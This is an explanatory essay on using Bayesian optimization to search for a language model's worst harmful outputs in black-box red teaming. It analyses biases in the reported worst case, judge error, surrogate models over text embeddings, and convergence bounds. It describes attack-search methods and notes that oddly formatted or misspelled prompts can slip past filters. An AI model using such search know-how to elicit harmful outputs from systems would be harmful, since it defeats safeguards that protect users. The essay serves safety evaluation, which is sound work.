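# Bayesian Optimization for Finding a Model's Worst Failures, and Whether the Worst Case It Reports Is Biased

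## Worst-case search on a fixed query budget

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding the highest value of a function when each evaluation is slow or expensive. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses that model's predictions to pick the next input to try. Red teams, which attack an AI model to find its weaknesses, can use the method to search for the input that draws the most harmful output. They then report the worst failure they found and its score. This report can make the AI model look safer than it is if the team missed the worst input, or more dangerous than it is if luck inflated the score of the input they found.

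The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that red teams, unlike fixed benchmarks, can design inputs to expose a particular system's worst-case behaviour. It also warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, especially when the team had limited access or resources.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) formalize the problem in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*. The tested model takes an input and returns an output. A judge, which may be a classifier, another model or a person, scores the output for harm. Lee and colleagues use a classifier that gives scores from −1 to 1, and they count any output scoring above 0 as offensive. The testers see outputs and scores but not the model's internal workings. They cannot search every possible input, so they first assemble an input pool, a finite list of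 candidates. For dialogue models, Lee and colleagues used pools of between 63,000 and one million utterances, taken from dialogue datasets or generated with a language model. The query budget is the number of times the testers may run the tested model. One experiment allowed 20,000 queries with a pool of a million, so at least 98 percent of the pool went untested.

An input's severity is the expected score the judge gives the model's output over repeated runs of that input, where a higher score is worse. The true worst case is the highest severity over all the inputs that the safety claim covers. If a company claims that its chatbot is safe for anyone who writes to it in English, the true worst case is the highest severity of any English message, including messages outside the pool.

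### Three goals

A red team may want to find the single worst input, find many different failures, or estimate how often failures occur. Each goal requires a different way of choosing tests, and achieving one may not help with the others.

Lee and colleagues use Bayesian optimization to find as many offensive outputs as the budget allows, while limiting how similar the successful inputs may be to one another. They count a barely offensive reply the same as an extreme one. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar aim. It reports 47 validated vulnerabilities in the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, against 12 for human experts on the same budget. That is a good result for a team that wants variety, but the count doesn't show how severe the worst of the 47 was.

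*The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) states that "discovery is not prevalence". A single verified failure, such as a model providing usable help with a chemical weapon, can justify a fix. But a claim about how often failures happen requires a defined population of uses, a procedure for sampling from it, and a denominator. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the statistical reason. If 520 independent test prompts produce no harmful output, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the harm rate for prompts of that kind is below 0.57 percent. But an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each in light of the last, has run only one trial. Bayesian optimization also chooses its tests this way, so dividing the number of failures it finds by the number of queries it uses does not give a failure rate.

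A model's worst-case error can be far higher than its typical error. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) tested vision networks on scenes that a computer program generates from settings for layout, lighting and shape, with a known correct answer for each image. In one task, the networks had to identify the pixels that belong to a chair. For networks trained on random scenes, the highest error in a sample of 65,536 random scenes averaged about 0.004, but a directed search found scenes with an average error of about 4.8, more than a thousand times higher. Networks trained on deliberately difficult scenes had a median error over three times as large, yet the worst error that the search found for them averaged only 0.72. Which networks are safer therefore depends on whether the tester cares more about typical or worst-case error.

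Engineers who test aircraft and vehicles in simulation divide the work in a related way. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. None of these is quite the search for the worst input, although engineers often look for a failure by minimizing a measure of safety, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a method for the third task can also perform the other two, because it has to map where the failures lie. That argument is reasonable for the survey's three tasks but does not extend to severity, since the most likely failure may be a mild one. Conversely, *Failure Probability Estimation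 for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that searches for individual failures tend to converge on one and leave the rest unexplored.

### Splitting the error in the report

For a team that does want the worst input, the error in its report has a simple structure. Let R be the reported score, s the severity of the input that the team names, P the highest severity in the pool, and W the true worst case. Then

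R − W = (R − s) − (P − s) − (W − P)

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives this identity, without its last term, for experiments in which a company tests several treatments and adopts the one with the best measured result. The company chooses only among the treatments it tested, so P and W are equal. A red team's safety claim usually covers more than its pool, so the identity needs the additional term W − P.

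R − s can be positive or negative in a single campaign, but its average is positive when scores are noisy, because the team picks the input with the highest score and a high score is partly luck. This average is the selection bias, also called the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. It appears wherever someone keeps the best of several noisy results. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), for example, derives it for AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one with the best measured gain.

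Neither P − s nor W − P can be negative. Their sum is the shortfall, W − s, known in optimization papers as simple regret. It is the true worst case minus the severity of the worst input found.

In an invented example, a team reports a score of 0.75 for an input whose severity is 0.50. The worst input in the pool has a severity of 0.90, and the worst possible input has a severity of 0.95.

| Source of error | Calculation | Effect on the report |
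|---|---|---|
| Luck in the reported score | 0.75 − 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Worse inputs missed in the pool | −(0.90 − 0.50) | −0.40 |
| Worse inputs outside the pool | −(0.95 − 0.90) | −0.05 |
| Total | 0.75 − 0.95 | −0.20 |

The reported score is 0.20 below the true worst case, even though it overstates the severity of the named input by half. If the team runs this input many more times and corrects its score to 0.50, the score describes the input accurately, but its distance from the true worst case grows from 0.20 to 0.45 because the inflation had offset part of the shortfall. Berman and colleagues note the same trade-off: for a given regret, an estimate that moves closer to the chosen option's true value can move further from the best option's. Rerunning the input is still worthwhile, since a developer needs to know how bad the named failure is, but the corrected score is best read as a lower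 limit on the true worst case.

The two parts of the shortfall also have different remedies. More queries, or better-chosen ones, can reduce what the team misses in the pool, but queries inside the pool cannot reveal an input outside it. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, similarly argues that an attacker who works within a predefined benchmark set cannot find a harm that the developers left out of it. Gaikwad found that non-English prompts exposed harms in an open-weight model that English benchmarks missed. A team can widen its pool, as Lee and colleagues do in a version of their method that replaces individual words in the pool's inputs. The same budget then has to cover a larger pool, so reducing W − P may increase P − s.

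### Two meanings of "optimistic"

From here on, an optimistic error is one that makes the tested model look safer than it is. In the invented case, the shortfall and the total error are both optimistic, while the lucky score makes the model look less safe than it is.

Optimization papers often use "optimistic" in the opposite sense. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) defines "optimistic bias" as the amount by which the estimated outcome of the chosen treatment exceeds its true outcome. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies the phrase to decisions that minimize a cost, where the estimated cost of the chosen decision is too low on average. The term fits these settings because the decision-maker wants a good outcome and the chosen option looks better than it is. A red team is maximizing harm, so a reported maximum that is too high makes the attack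 look more effective than it is and the model look worse. Someone who reads in an optimization paper that a reported maximum has an optimistic bias could therefore think a model is less safe than the reported maximum suggests, when it is actually safer.

### Deterministic and random targets

Whether both errors are present depends on randomness. If an input always produces the same output and the judge always gives that output the same score, one query reveals the input's severity exactly, so R equals s and only the shortfall remains. The report can then be correct or too low, but not too high, as long as the team reports a score it has measured. If the team instead reports a statistical model's prediction, the report can be too high even without noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises* constructs a case in which the predicted outcome of the chosen treatment is more than half the best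 achievable value and the true outcome is zero.

The vision networks that Nugent and Deng tested come close to the deterministic case, because the program always draws the same scene from the same settings and a formula computes the error. They define the worst case as the supremum of the error (its least upper bound) over all possible settings, and they acknowledge that no finite number of queries can compute it. Their search used two million queries on each network. They then tested each network on the worst scenes found for the others. This raised the worst known error by at most 5 percent in a task with 25 settings, but by a factor of 2.65 for the networks trained on difficult scenes in a task with 69 settings. Noise in the scores cannot explain the increase, so all of it is error that the search had missed, and the true worst case may be higher still.

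Language models usually sample their outputs, so the same input can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Kaur cites the published documentation of Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and one of the four prompts it flagged disrupted the model in only about half of the responses. With a yes-or-no judge, such a prompt has a severity of about 0.5, but a single query returns either 0 or 1. A score of 1 overstates the severity, while a score of 0 may lead the team to abandon a bad input, which adds to the shortfall. Repeat runs would reduce this noise, but they use up queries that could have gone to new inputs.

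Repeating a prompt can also change what the team measures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, consider a prompt that succeeds in 1 percent of runs. The chance of at least one success in 392 runs is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 percent. A team that averages the scores from these runs would put the prompt's severity at about 0.01, while a team that keeps the highest score would almost certainly record a 1. The highest score does not estimate severity, though it may be more relevant for an attacker who can try hundreds of times.

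### The judge's score and real harm

Severity is an average of the judge's scores, so even a report with no error in the sense above can be wrong about harm. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from an "oracle" that applies the intended definition of harm correctly. For a yes-or-no judge, they show that the expected success rate equals the true rate of harmful outputs times the share of them the judge catches, plus the true rate of harmless outputs times the share of them it wrongly flags. The same formula applies to repeated runs of one input, so if a judge wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless outputs, an input that never causes harm still has a severity of 0.10.

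Judges disagree most about the outputs a worst-case search looks for. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses from two language models under attack. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent, while one human annotator's labels gave 4.2 percent for one model and 5.0 percent for the other. All eight judges agreed on 928 responses, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the annotator labelled as successful attacks.

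A search for high scores can make judge error a bigger problem, because it collects the judge's mistakes along with real failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on outputs from several attacks and found that accuracy often fell to near chance. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, generates many outputs and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful, and much of its apparent success came from false positives. The human labels covered only outputs that another judge had already flagged, so the accuracy figures don't measure judges' performance on ordinary text. They are still relevant to a worst-case report, which also takes its headline example from outputs a judge has scored highly. Repeat runs average out noise in the scores, but they don't correct a judge's consistent errors on a certain kind of output. The team needs someone with relevant expertise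 to examine the top-scoring output before treating its score as a measure of harm.

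## How the surrogate and expected improvement choose each test

Bayesian optimization uses extra computation to reduce the number of queries. It fits a statistical model, called the surrogate, to past results. An acquisition function then uses the surrogate's predictions to score every untested input, and the input with the highest score is tested next. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, and the usual acquisition function is expected improvement (EI). *On bayesian methods for seeking the extremum* (Močkus, 1975) proposed EI for functions without noise. *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions* (Jones, Schonlau and Welch, 1998) made it popular among engineers, for whom one simulated car crash could take twenty hours of computing. That paper and some later ones minimize the objective, so their formulas need a change of sign for a red team, which maximizes it.

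### The loop

A campaign runs as follows.

1. The team tests an initial set of inputs, which it picks without using any scores.
2. It fits the surrogate to the results. Every untested input in the pool now has a predicted severity and an uncertainty.
3. It computes the acquisition function for every untested input and picks the input with the highest value.
4. It runs the tested model on that input, and the judge scores the output.
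5. It adds the score to the results, refits the surrogate and returns to step 3, until the query budget runs out.

The initial tests are necessary because expected improvement can be unreliable when the surrogate has little data (Bull, 2011, *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*). Lee and colleagues draw theirs at random from the pool. Jones and colleagues spread theirs evenly over the range of each variable and recommend about ten tests per variable, so a problem with six variables starts with 65. This rule is hard to apply to text because red teams commonly describe a prompt by several hundred numbers, and ten tests for each would take thousands of queries. Jones and colleagues relaxed the rule for an electronic circuit with 36 variables, using 120 runs because they expected many of the variables to have little effect.

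Long campaigns also need shortcuts in steps 2 and 3, because the time needed for an exact Gaussian process fit grows with the cube of the number of results. Lee and colleagues fit theirs to at most 1,000 results at a time, chosen to be unlike one another. Late in a campaign of 20,000 queries, each fit therefore uses about a twentieth of the results so far. They also test ten inputs per round instead of one. They select ten dissimilar inputs from the 200 untested ones with the highest acquisition values, since ten near-copies of the same prompt would waste most of the round.

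### From scores to predictions

A Gaussian process treats the severities of any finite set of inputs as jointly normal. Two ingredients define it. The prior mean m is the severity that the team expects of an input before any tests. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the severities of two inputs x and x′. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = τ² exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here d is the distance between the two inputs, τ² is the prior variance of severity, and ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which the correlation fades. The correlation is 0.61 between inputs one length scale apart and 0.01 between inputs three length scales apart.

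Suppose the team has tested n inputs and received the scores y, each equal to the input's severity plus independent normal noise with variance v. The severity of an untested input x then has a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

μ(x) = m + kₓᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ kₓ

The term y − m lists how far each score is above or below the prior mean. The vector kₓ holds the covariances between x and each tested input, so that nearby tests count for more. K is the table of covariances among the tested inputs. Inverting it corrects for overlap, so that ten almost identical prompts don't count as ten independent pieces of evidence. Adding the noise variance v to the diagonal of K (I is the identity matrix) reduces the weight of every score. In the second formula, k(x, x) is the uncertainty before any tests, and the term after the minus sign is how much the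 tests have reduced it.

When scores are noisy, part of a high score may be luck, so the surrogate predicts a severity closer to the prior mean. For example, suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1 and a single test scores 1.0. Without noise, the predicted severity at the tested input is 1.0, with no remaining uncertainty. With a noise variance of 0.25, the prediction falls to 1/1.25, or 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.45.

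The scores appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. For a fixed kernel, the variance depends only on where the team has tested and how noisy the tests were. A very bad score therefore changes the predictions for nearby inputs, but it reduces their variance by the same amount as an ordinary score would.

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) notes that almost all work on the method assumes normal noise with the same variance everywhere. A yes-or-no judge breaks this assumption. The variance of a single score is 0.25 for an input the judge flags in half of its runs, but about 0.05 for an input it flags in 5 percent of runs. The formulas still work if each tested input gets its own noise variance in place of the common v. The team then has to estimate that variance, usually by running that input several times.

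### The formula for expected improvement

Let b be the incumbent, the current best value. Without noise, b is the highest score so far. An input x improves on the incumbent by f(x) − b if its severity f(x) is above b, and by zero otherwise. Expected improvement is the average of this improvement over the surrogate's distribution for f(x).

To compute it, write f(x) = μ + σu, where u is a standard normal variable, and let z = (μ − b)/σ. The input beats the incumbent when u is greater than −z, so

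EI = ∫ (μ − b + σu) φ(u) du, taken from −z to infinity,

where φ is the standard normal density. The integral splits in two. The first part is μ − b times the probability that u exceeds −z, which is Φ(z), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The second part is σ times the integral of uφ(u). Since the derivative of φ(u) is −uφ(u), that integral equals φ(z). The result is

EI = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z)

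*Practical Efficient Global Optimization is No-regret* (2026) calls the difference between the prediction and the incumbent the exploitation part of this formula, and the standard deviation σ the exploration part. The first raises EI for inputs with bad predicted outcomes, and the second raises it for inputs whose predictions are uncertain. The formula sets the balance between them, so the team has no setting to adjust. Jones and colleagues show that EI rises at the rate Φ(z) as the prediction rises and at the rate φ(z) as σ rises. When the prediction is well below the incumbent, φ(z) is larger, so extra uncertainty adds more to an input's EI than an equal increase in predicted severity.

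To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1 and the length scale is 1, where a score of 0 is the average severity in the pool. The team has run one noise-free test, and its score of 1.0 is the incumbent. At distance d from the tested input, the surrogate's mean μ is exp(−d²/2) and its standard deviation σ is the square root of 1 − μ².

| Distance from the tested input | Predicted severity μ | Standard deviation σ | (μ − b) Φ(z) | σ φ(z) | EI |
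|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.47 | −0.047 | 0.182 | 0.135 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.75 | −0.109 | 0.269 | 0.160 |
| 3.0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.160 | 0.245 | 0.085 |

EI peaks at about 0.16 near a distance of 0.9, so the next test goes to the edge of the known bad region. Closer inputs have higher predicted severities, but their uncertainty is too small to make a severity much above 1.0 likely. Predictions for distant inputs are much more uncertain, but they are one point below the incumbent.

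This preference does not last. Suppose further tests nearby all came out at or below 1.0, and one remaining neighbour has a predicted severity of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its z is −1 and its EI is 0.008, about a tenth of the 0.085 for an input in an unexplored region, so the search moves there. Jones and colleagues show the same switch in a one-dimensional minimization problem with five initial tests. EI had one peak at x = 2.8, beside the lowest known value, and a lower one at x = 8.3, in a wide gap between tests. After the search tested 2.8, EI was highest at 8.8.

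A search thus divides its queries according to how quickly the surrogate's uncertainty shrinks in the bad regions already found. It stays in a region as long as every new test there raises the incumbent. Once the scores level off, further tests shrink the remaining uncertainty until EI is higher somewhere else, and the search moves there.

### The length scale as an assumption

In the example, the surrogate predicts a severity of 0.01 for an input at distance 3. This is almost exactly the prior mean, because with a length scale of 1 the one available score has almost no effect on the prediction for an input so far away. With a length scale of 3, the same score gives that input a predicted severity of 0.61, a standard deviation of 0.80 and an EI of 0.159, nearly double the EI at a length scale of 1. The length scale is an assumption about how quickly severity changes from one input to the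 next, and in unexplored regions it determines most of the prediction.

Teams normally estimate the length scale from the scores. Jones and colleagues choose the kernel settings that make the observed scores most probable, and Lee and colleagues do the same after adding a prior distribution over the settings. Both methods can give each variable its own length scale, so severity can change quickly along one variable and hardly at all along another. But a few dozen scores provide little information about hundreds of length scales. The usual formulas also leave out the error in the estimated settings, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge makes the stated uncertainty slightly too small in small samples.

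The problem can be worse for a well-defended model. Jones and colleagues estimate the prior variance from the squared differences between the scores and their mean, adjusted for correlation. If every initial prompt gets the same refusal and the same score, those differences are all zero, so the estimated variance is too. The surrogate then has no uncertainty anywhere and expected improvement is zero for every untested input, even though the team has learned only that a few random prompts are harmless. A prior distribution over the settings, or a fixed lower limit on the variance, prevents this. Bull proves a related result, that expected improvement with standard estimates of the kernel settings never finds the optimum of some smooth functions.

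A team can check its surrogate by cross-validation, without running any new queries. The team leaves out one result at a time, predicts it from the others, and divides the error by the predicted standard deviation. Jones and colleagues accept a surrogate if these ratios fall roughly between −3 and 3. On one standard test function with 21 results, one ratio reached about 4 and the rest showed a systematic trend. After they took logarithms of the scores, every ratio fell within the limits. The predictions were still fairly inaccurate, but the predicted standard deviations now correctly reflected the size of the errors, and expected improvement depends on this. The check covers only the regions the team has tested, so it cannot confirm the length scale elsewhere.

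### Distances between texts

This method requires a distance between inputs. An engineer can measure the distance between two wing shapes in centimetres, but two prompts have no obvious distance. The standard solution is an embedding model, a neural network that turns each text into a long list of numbers and places texts with similar meanings close together. Lee and colleagues embed each prompt with a pretrained sentence model and apply a Matérn kernel, a relative of the squared-exponential kernel that allows less smooth functions. *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) embeds candidate computer programs and uses a squared-exponential kernel on the distances between them to estimate each program's quality before running it in full. *AutoODD* (2025), a system for auditing black-box models, divides the description of a test into categories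 and fits a separate Gaussian process to each category's embedding.

The surrogate is useful only if inputs with similar embeddings have similar severities. Embeddings capture what a text means, but the tested model's response may depend on something else. Two prompts that ask for the same dangerous instructions can have similar embeddings even if the model refuses one and answers the other because an odd format or a misspelled keyword got it past a filter.

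Suppose the team tests the harmless version first and gets a noise-free score of −1.0, while the incumbent is 1.0. With the earlier example's settings, the dangerous version at distance 0.3 has a predicted severity of −0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so its EI is less than a trillionth. Unless the pool is very small, the search will use all its remaining tests on other inputs. This error is optimistic because missing the dangerous version adds to the shortfall, and nothing in the results reveals it.

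If the team happens to test both versions, the refitted surrogate can treat the difference in scores as noise, which averages the two scores and smooths away the failure. Or it can shorten the length scale, so that each score has little effect on predictions for nearby inputs. In the extreme case, the kernel makes all inputs independent. Zhou, Ma and Blaschko (2023), in *A Corrected Expected Improvement Acquisition Function Under Noisy Observations*, note that Bayesian optimization then becomes random search. The method's advantage over random testing therefore depends on how well the embedding reflects the tested model's behaviour.

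Better features can improve the surrogate's predictions. Scoring the offensiveness of a prompt takes very little compute compared with running the tested model, so Lee and colleagues add that score to the embedding. In four pools of dialogue prompts, its correlation with the score of the model's reply ranged from 0.24 to 0.46. A linear prediction from the prompt's offensiveness would thus explain between 6 and 21 percent of the variation in the reply scores. This makes the prompt score worth including, but most of the variation has other sources.

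Values as small as a trillionth also cause a numerical problem. Over much of a pool, EI can be so close to zero that rounding errors hide the differences between inputs, which a program needs to guide its search for the maximum. *Joint Parameter and State-Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes maximizing the logarithm of EI instead, which preserves the ranking of the inputs and keeps the differences between them detectable.

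### Noisy scores and the choice of incumbent

When scores are noisy, the team does not know the severity of even the best input it has tested, so it must decide what value a new test has to beat. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, analyse three common incumbents:

- The best observation is the highest score received so far.
- The best posterior mean at a tested input is the highest predicted severity μ among the inputs that the team has tested.
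- The best posterior mean anywhere is the highest μ over all inputs, tested or not.

The first two are the same number without noise, but they can lead to different searches when scores are noisy. In an invented example, one input has a severity of 1.0, and its scores have a variance of 0.8. The team runs it once and gets 1.8, which is not unusual because it is less than one standard deviation above the input's severity. With a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, the surrogate predicts 1.8/(1 + 0.8) = 1.0 for this input, which happens to equal its severity.

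Three other inputs are candidates for the next query. The first is a neighbour of the lucky input, at distance 0.5. The second is far away, in a region where the tested model behaves consistently and scores have little noise. Predicted severities at the tests around it are all below 1.0 but rise towards it, and its own is 1.20. The third is in a region with no tests yet. The highest observation is 1.8, the highest posterior mean at a tested input is 1.0, and the highest posterior mean anywhere is 1.2.

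| Candidate | μ | σ | EI, best observation | EI, best mean at a tested input | EI, best mean anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour of the lucky input | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.041 | 0.245 | 0.168 |
| Promising input elsewhere | 1.20 | 0.20 | below 0.001 | 0.217 | 0.080 |
| Unexplored input | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.014 | 0.083 | 0.056 |

The search tests the neighbour whichever incumbent it uses. If the lucky input had scored its true severity of 1.0, a search that uses the best observation as its incumbent would have tested the promising input, which would have had an EI of 0.217, compared with 0.112 for the neighbour and 0.083 for the unexplored input. The lucky score changed the choice by raising the neighbour's predicted severity from 0.49 to 0.88 and the value to beat from 1.0 to 1.8, which is three standard deviations above the prediction for the promising input.

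Using a posterior mean as the incumbent removes the second effect but not the first. Using the best observation removes neither, and it ranks the promising input last even though that input is probably worse than anything the team has found. Other researchers have called this incumbent "brittle", and Wang and colleagues prove weaker guarantees for it than for the two posterior means. To use the best posterior mean anywhere, the team must search the whole input space for it. With a finite pool, this takes little extra computation because the team already computes a prediction for every input.

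Even with a posterior mean, the ordinary formula treats the incumbent as a known number. In the example, the predicted severity of the lucky input is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.67. If the input turns out to be less severe than predicted, its neighbour probably will too, so the neighbour is less likely to beat it than the two separate uncertainties suggest. Zhou and colleagues correct for this. They define improvement as f(x) − f(x⁺), where x⁺ is the tested input with the highest posterior mean, and they replace σ² in the formula by the variance of that difference:

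s² = σ²(x) + σ²(x⁺) − 2c(x, x⁺)

Here c is the posterior covariance of the two severities. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, so the corrected EI is (μ(x) − μ(x⁺)) Φ(z) + s φ(z), with z = (μ(x) − μ(x⁺))/s. Without noise, the severity of x⁺ is known, so its variance and c are both zero, and the formula reduces to ordinary EI.

In the example, the correction makes the search test the promising input instead of the neighbour. The neighbour's standard deviation falls from 0.75 to 0.48, and its EI falls from 0.245 to 0.137. The promising input's severity is unrelated to the lucky one's, and its standard deviation rises from 0.20 to 0.70 and its EI from 0.217 to 0.389. Zhou and colleagues found that the corrected rule outperformed ordinary EI on four test functions with artificial noise, although a different corrected rule did slightly better on one of them. They expect the differences between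 acquisition functions to become negligible when noise is extreme or the inputs have many dimensions. If they are right, the correction may help little in searches over text embeddings, which typically have many dimensions.

Neither formula guarantees that the team will discover that the incumbent's score was lucky. The corrected EI of the incumbent, x⁺, is always zero because an input cannot improve on itself, so the rule never reruns it. Lee and colleagues' search never reruns the incumbent either, because it excludes every input it has already tested. Reruns therefore need a separate rule. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization*, run each chosen input several times, average the scores and estimate the noise variance from their spread. With a budget of 1,000 queries and five runs per input, a team can test only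 200 inputs. Wang, Xia and colleagues' analysis favours increasing the runs per input in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, so most of a larger budget still goes to new inputs.

The same paper uses one rule to guide the search and another to pick the input to report. Translated to maximization, its incumbent is the highest value of μ + cσ over all inputs, where c is a positive number that reflects how far the surrogate's predictions may be wrong. This incumbent is higher than either posterior mean, and only inputs with a large σ have much chance of exceeding it, so the search explores more. A lucky score also produces a high incumbent, but its level depends on chance instead of the surrogate's remaining uncertainty. For the final report, Wang and colleagues reverse the sign and choose the tested input with the highest μ − cσ. With c = 1, an input with a predicted severity of 0.9 and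 a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.80, while the lucky input scores 0.33. This rule keeps a red team from reporting an input whose apparent severity rests on a single run.

### Other acquisition functions and the one-step limit

Two common alternatives to EI do not use an incumbent. An upper confidence bound scores each input by μ + cσ, with c set by the team, and tests the input with the highest score. Thompson sampling draws one function at random from the surrogate's distribution and tests the input where that function is highest. In the first worked example, an upper confidence bound with c = 2 would test an input at a distance of about 1.27, somewhat further out than the 0.9 chosen by EI, and a larger c would move the test further out. *Online Surrogate Repair* (2026) argues that comparing inputs with the best score so far gives EI an advantage, because EI stops prioritizing regions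 that cannot beat that score.

The rules also have different origins. *Adjusted Expected Improvement for Cumulative Regret Minimization in Noisy Bayesian Optimization* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) traces upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling to problems in which the result of every trial matters, such as treating a series of patients. A method for such problems should perform well on average over the whole series. Expected improvement suits a search in which only the best result matters. Red teaming is such a search, because 999 harmless replies only use up queries if the thousandth reply exposes a severe failure.

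Expected improvement measures only the gain expected from the next test. Bull describes it as the strategy that would be best if the search always stopped after that test. It doesn't include the value of using the result to choose later tests. Two inputs that have the same μ and σ and are unlikely to beat the incumbent get the same EI, even if one's score would show whether a large unexplored region is dangerous and the other is in an isolated corner of the pool. Planning several tests ahead would correct this, but the computation quickly becomes impractical.

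The short horizon matters most when a team uses EI to decide when to stop searching. Jones and colleagues stopped their searches when the highest EI fell below 1 percent of the best value found. On two of four test functions, the true error at that point was still above 1 percent, at 1.7 and 1.9 percent. On the second of these, which had six variables, the search stopped after 84 evaluations but would have needed 121 to come within 1 percent. Jones and colleagues give two reasons. The surrogate's uncertainty was somewhat too small because it ignored errors in the estimated kernel settings. EI also measures the gain from only one more test, which is smaller than the gain from all the tests that could still follow. For a red team, both problems make the worst failure found look closer to the true worst case than it is. When they required EI to stay below the threshold twice in a row, the true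 errors on the two functions fell to 0.5 and 0.6 percent. The test functions were smooth and noise-free, with at most six variables, and a team has much less reason to trust a low EI when its surrogate uses text embeddings.

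## What is proved about how close the search gets

Convergence theorems describe how the shortfall changes as the query budget grows. Most assume noise-free scores and a continuous input space, such as a box in which each of d variables can take any value within a range. The true worst case is then the highest severity in that space, and the theorems do not cover inputs outside it.

They also make one of two assumptions about how severity relates to the surrogate's kernel. The first is that severity is a fixed function in the kernel's reproducing-kernel Hilbert space, which consists of weighted sums of kernel bumps centred on different inputs, and the limits of such sums. Each function in this space has a norm B, a number that grows as the function becomes taller or more jagged. The second is that severity is a random draw from the Gaussian process itself. Such a draw is rougher than the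 functions in the space and almost never belongs to it, so the two assumptions hardly overlap.

### Convergence with a fixed kernel

*Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* (Vazquez and Bect, 2007) proves that, under either assumption, EI with a fixed prior eventually tests every region of the input space, however small (for random draws, with probability one). Some tests therefore come arbitrarily close to the worst input, and because severity is continuous, the shortfall shrinks to zero. The paper leaves open whether this holds for every continuous function.

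The proof works by contradiction. The input space is bounded, so an endless series of tests must include inputs arbitrarily close to earlier ones. Near an earlier test, the surrogate predicts almost the same score with almost no uncertainty, so it predicts almost no improvement on the incumbent. The EI of the chosen inputs therefore comes arbitrarily close to zero. If the search never entered some region, the uncertainty at that region's centre would stay above a fixed level, and so would the EI. But the search always picks the input with the highest EI, so it would eventually have tested that centre. The claim about uncertainty requires a kernel that allows enough roughness. Matérn kernels do, but the squared-exponential kernel does not.

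For a finite pool without noise, convergence is trivial. Tested inputs have an EI of zero and untested ones normally have a positive EI, so the search never repeats an input and eventually tests the whole pool. A red team whose budget covers perhaps 2 percent of the pool needs to know how close the search gets to the worst case within that budget, which depends on the rate of convergence.

### The rate and the number of variables

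In 2011, Bull bounded the shortfall for functions in the kernel's space. After n queries with a fixed prior, it is at most of order n^(−min(ν,1)/d), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of variables and ν (nu) is the kernel's smoothness. Random draws from a Matérn prior have continuous derivatives of every order below ν. If ν is at least 1, and ignoring constants, a hundredfold increase in queries shrinks this bound by a factor of 10 with 2 variables but only 1.26 with 20.

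A newer result removes the cap at 1. *Convergence Rates of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling for Efficient Global Optimization* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports that Vázquez and Petit have proved a bound of order n^(−ν/d) for EI with a fixed Matérn prior. The table shows how much each bound shrinks when the budget grows a hundredfold.

| Number of variables | Bull's bound, any ν ≥ 1 | 2026 bound, ν = 5/2 |
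|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 316 |
| 20 | 1.26 | 1.78 |
| 300 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

Smoothness helps a great deal with 2 variables and very little with 300, which is a typical order of magnitude for a text embedding.

No other search rule can guarantee a better rate. Bull proves this by dividing the input space into 2n equal cells. A team with n tests leaves at least n cells untested, and any of them could contain a bump of high severity. The limit on the norm restricts a bump of width w to a height of order w^ν. Each cell has a width of order n^(−1/d), so the search can miss a bump with a height of order n^(−ν/d). Halving the cell width takes four times as many cells with 2 variables and about a million times as many with 20.

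The same argument applies to Thompson sampling, a regular grid or a human expert. Bull shows that evenly spread tests, chosen without looking at any scores, achieve the best possible rate when the team fits a smooth function to the results. A red team therefore can't use these rates to justify choosing EI over a grid. It would have to justify EI by its performance on ordinary functions, where Bull expects a grid to do badly.

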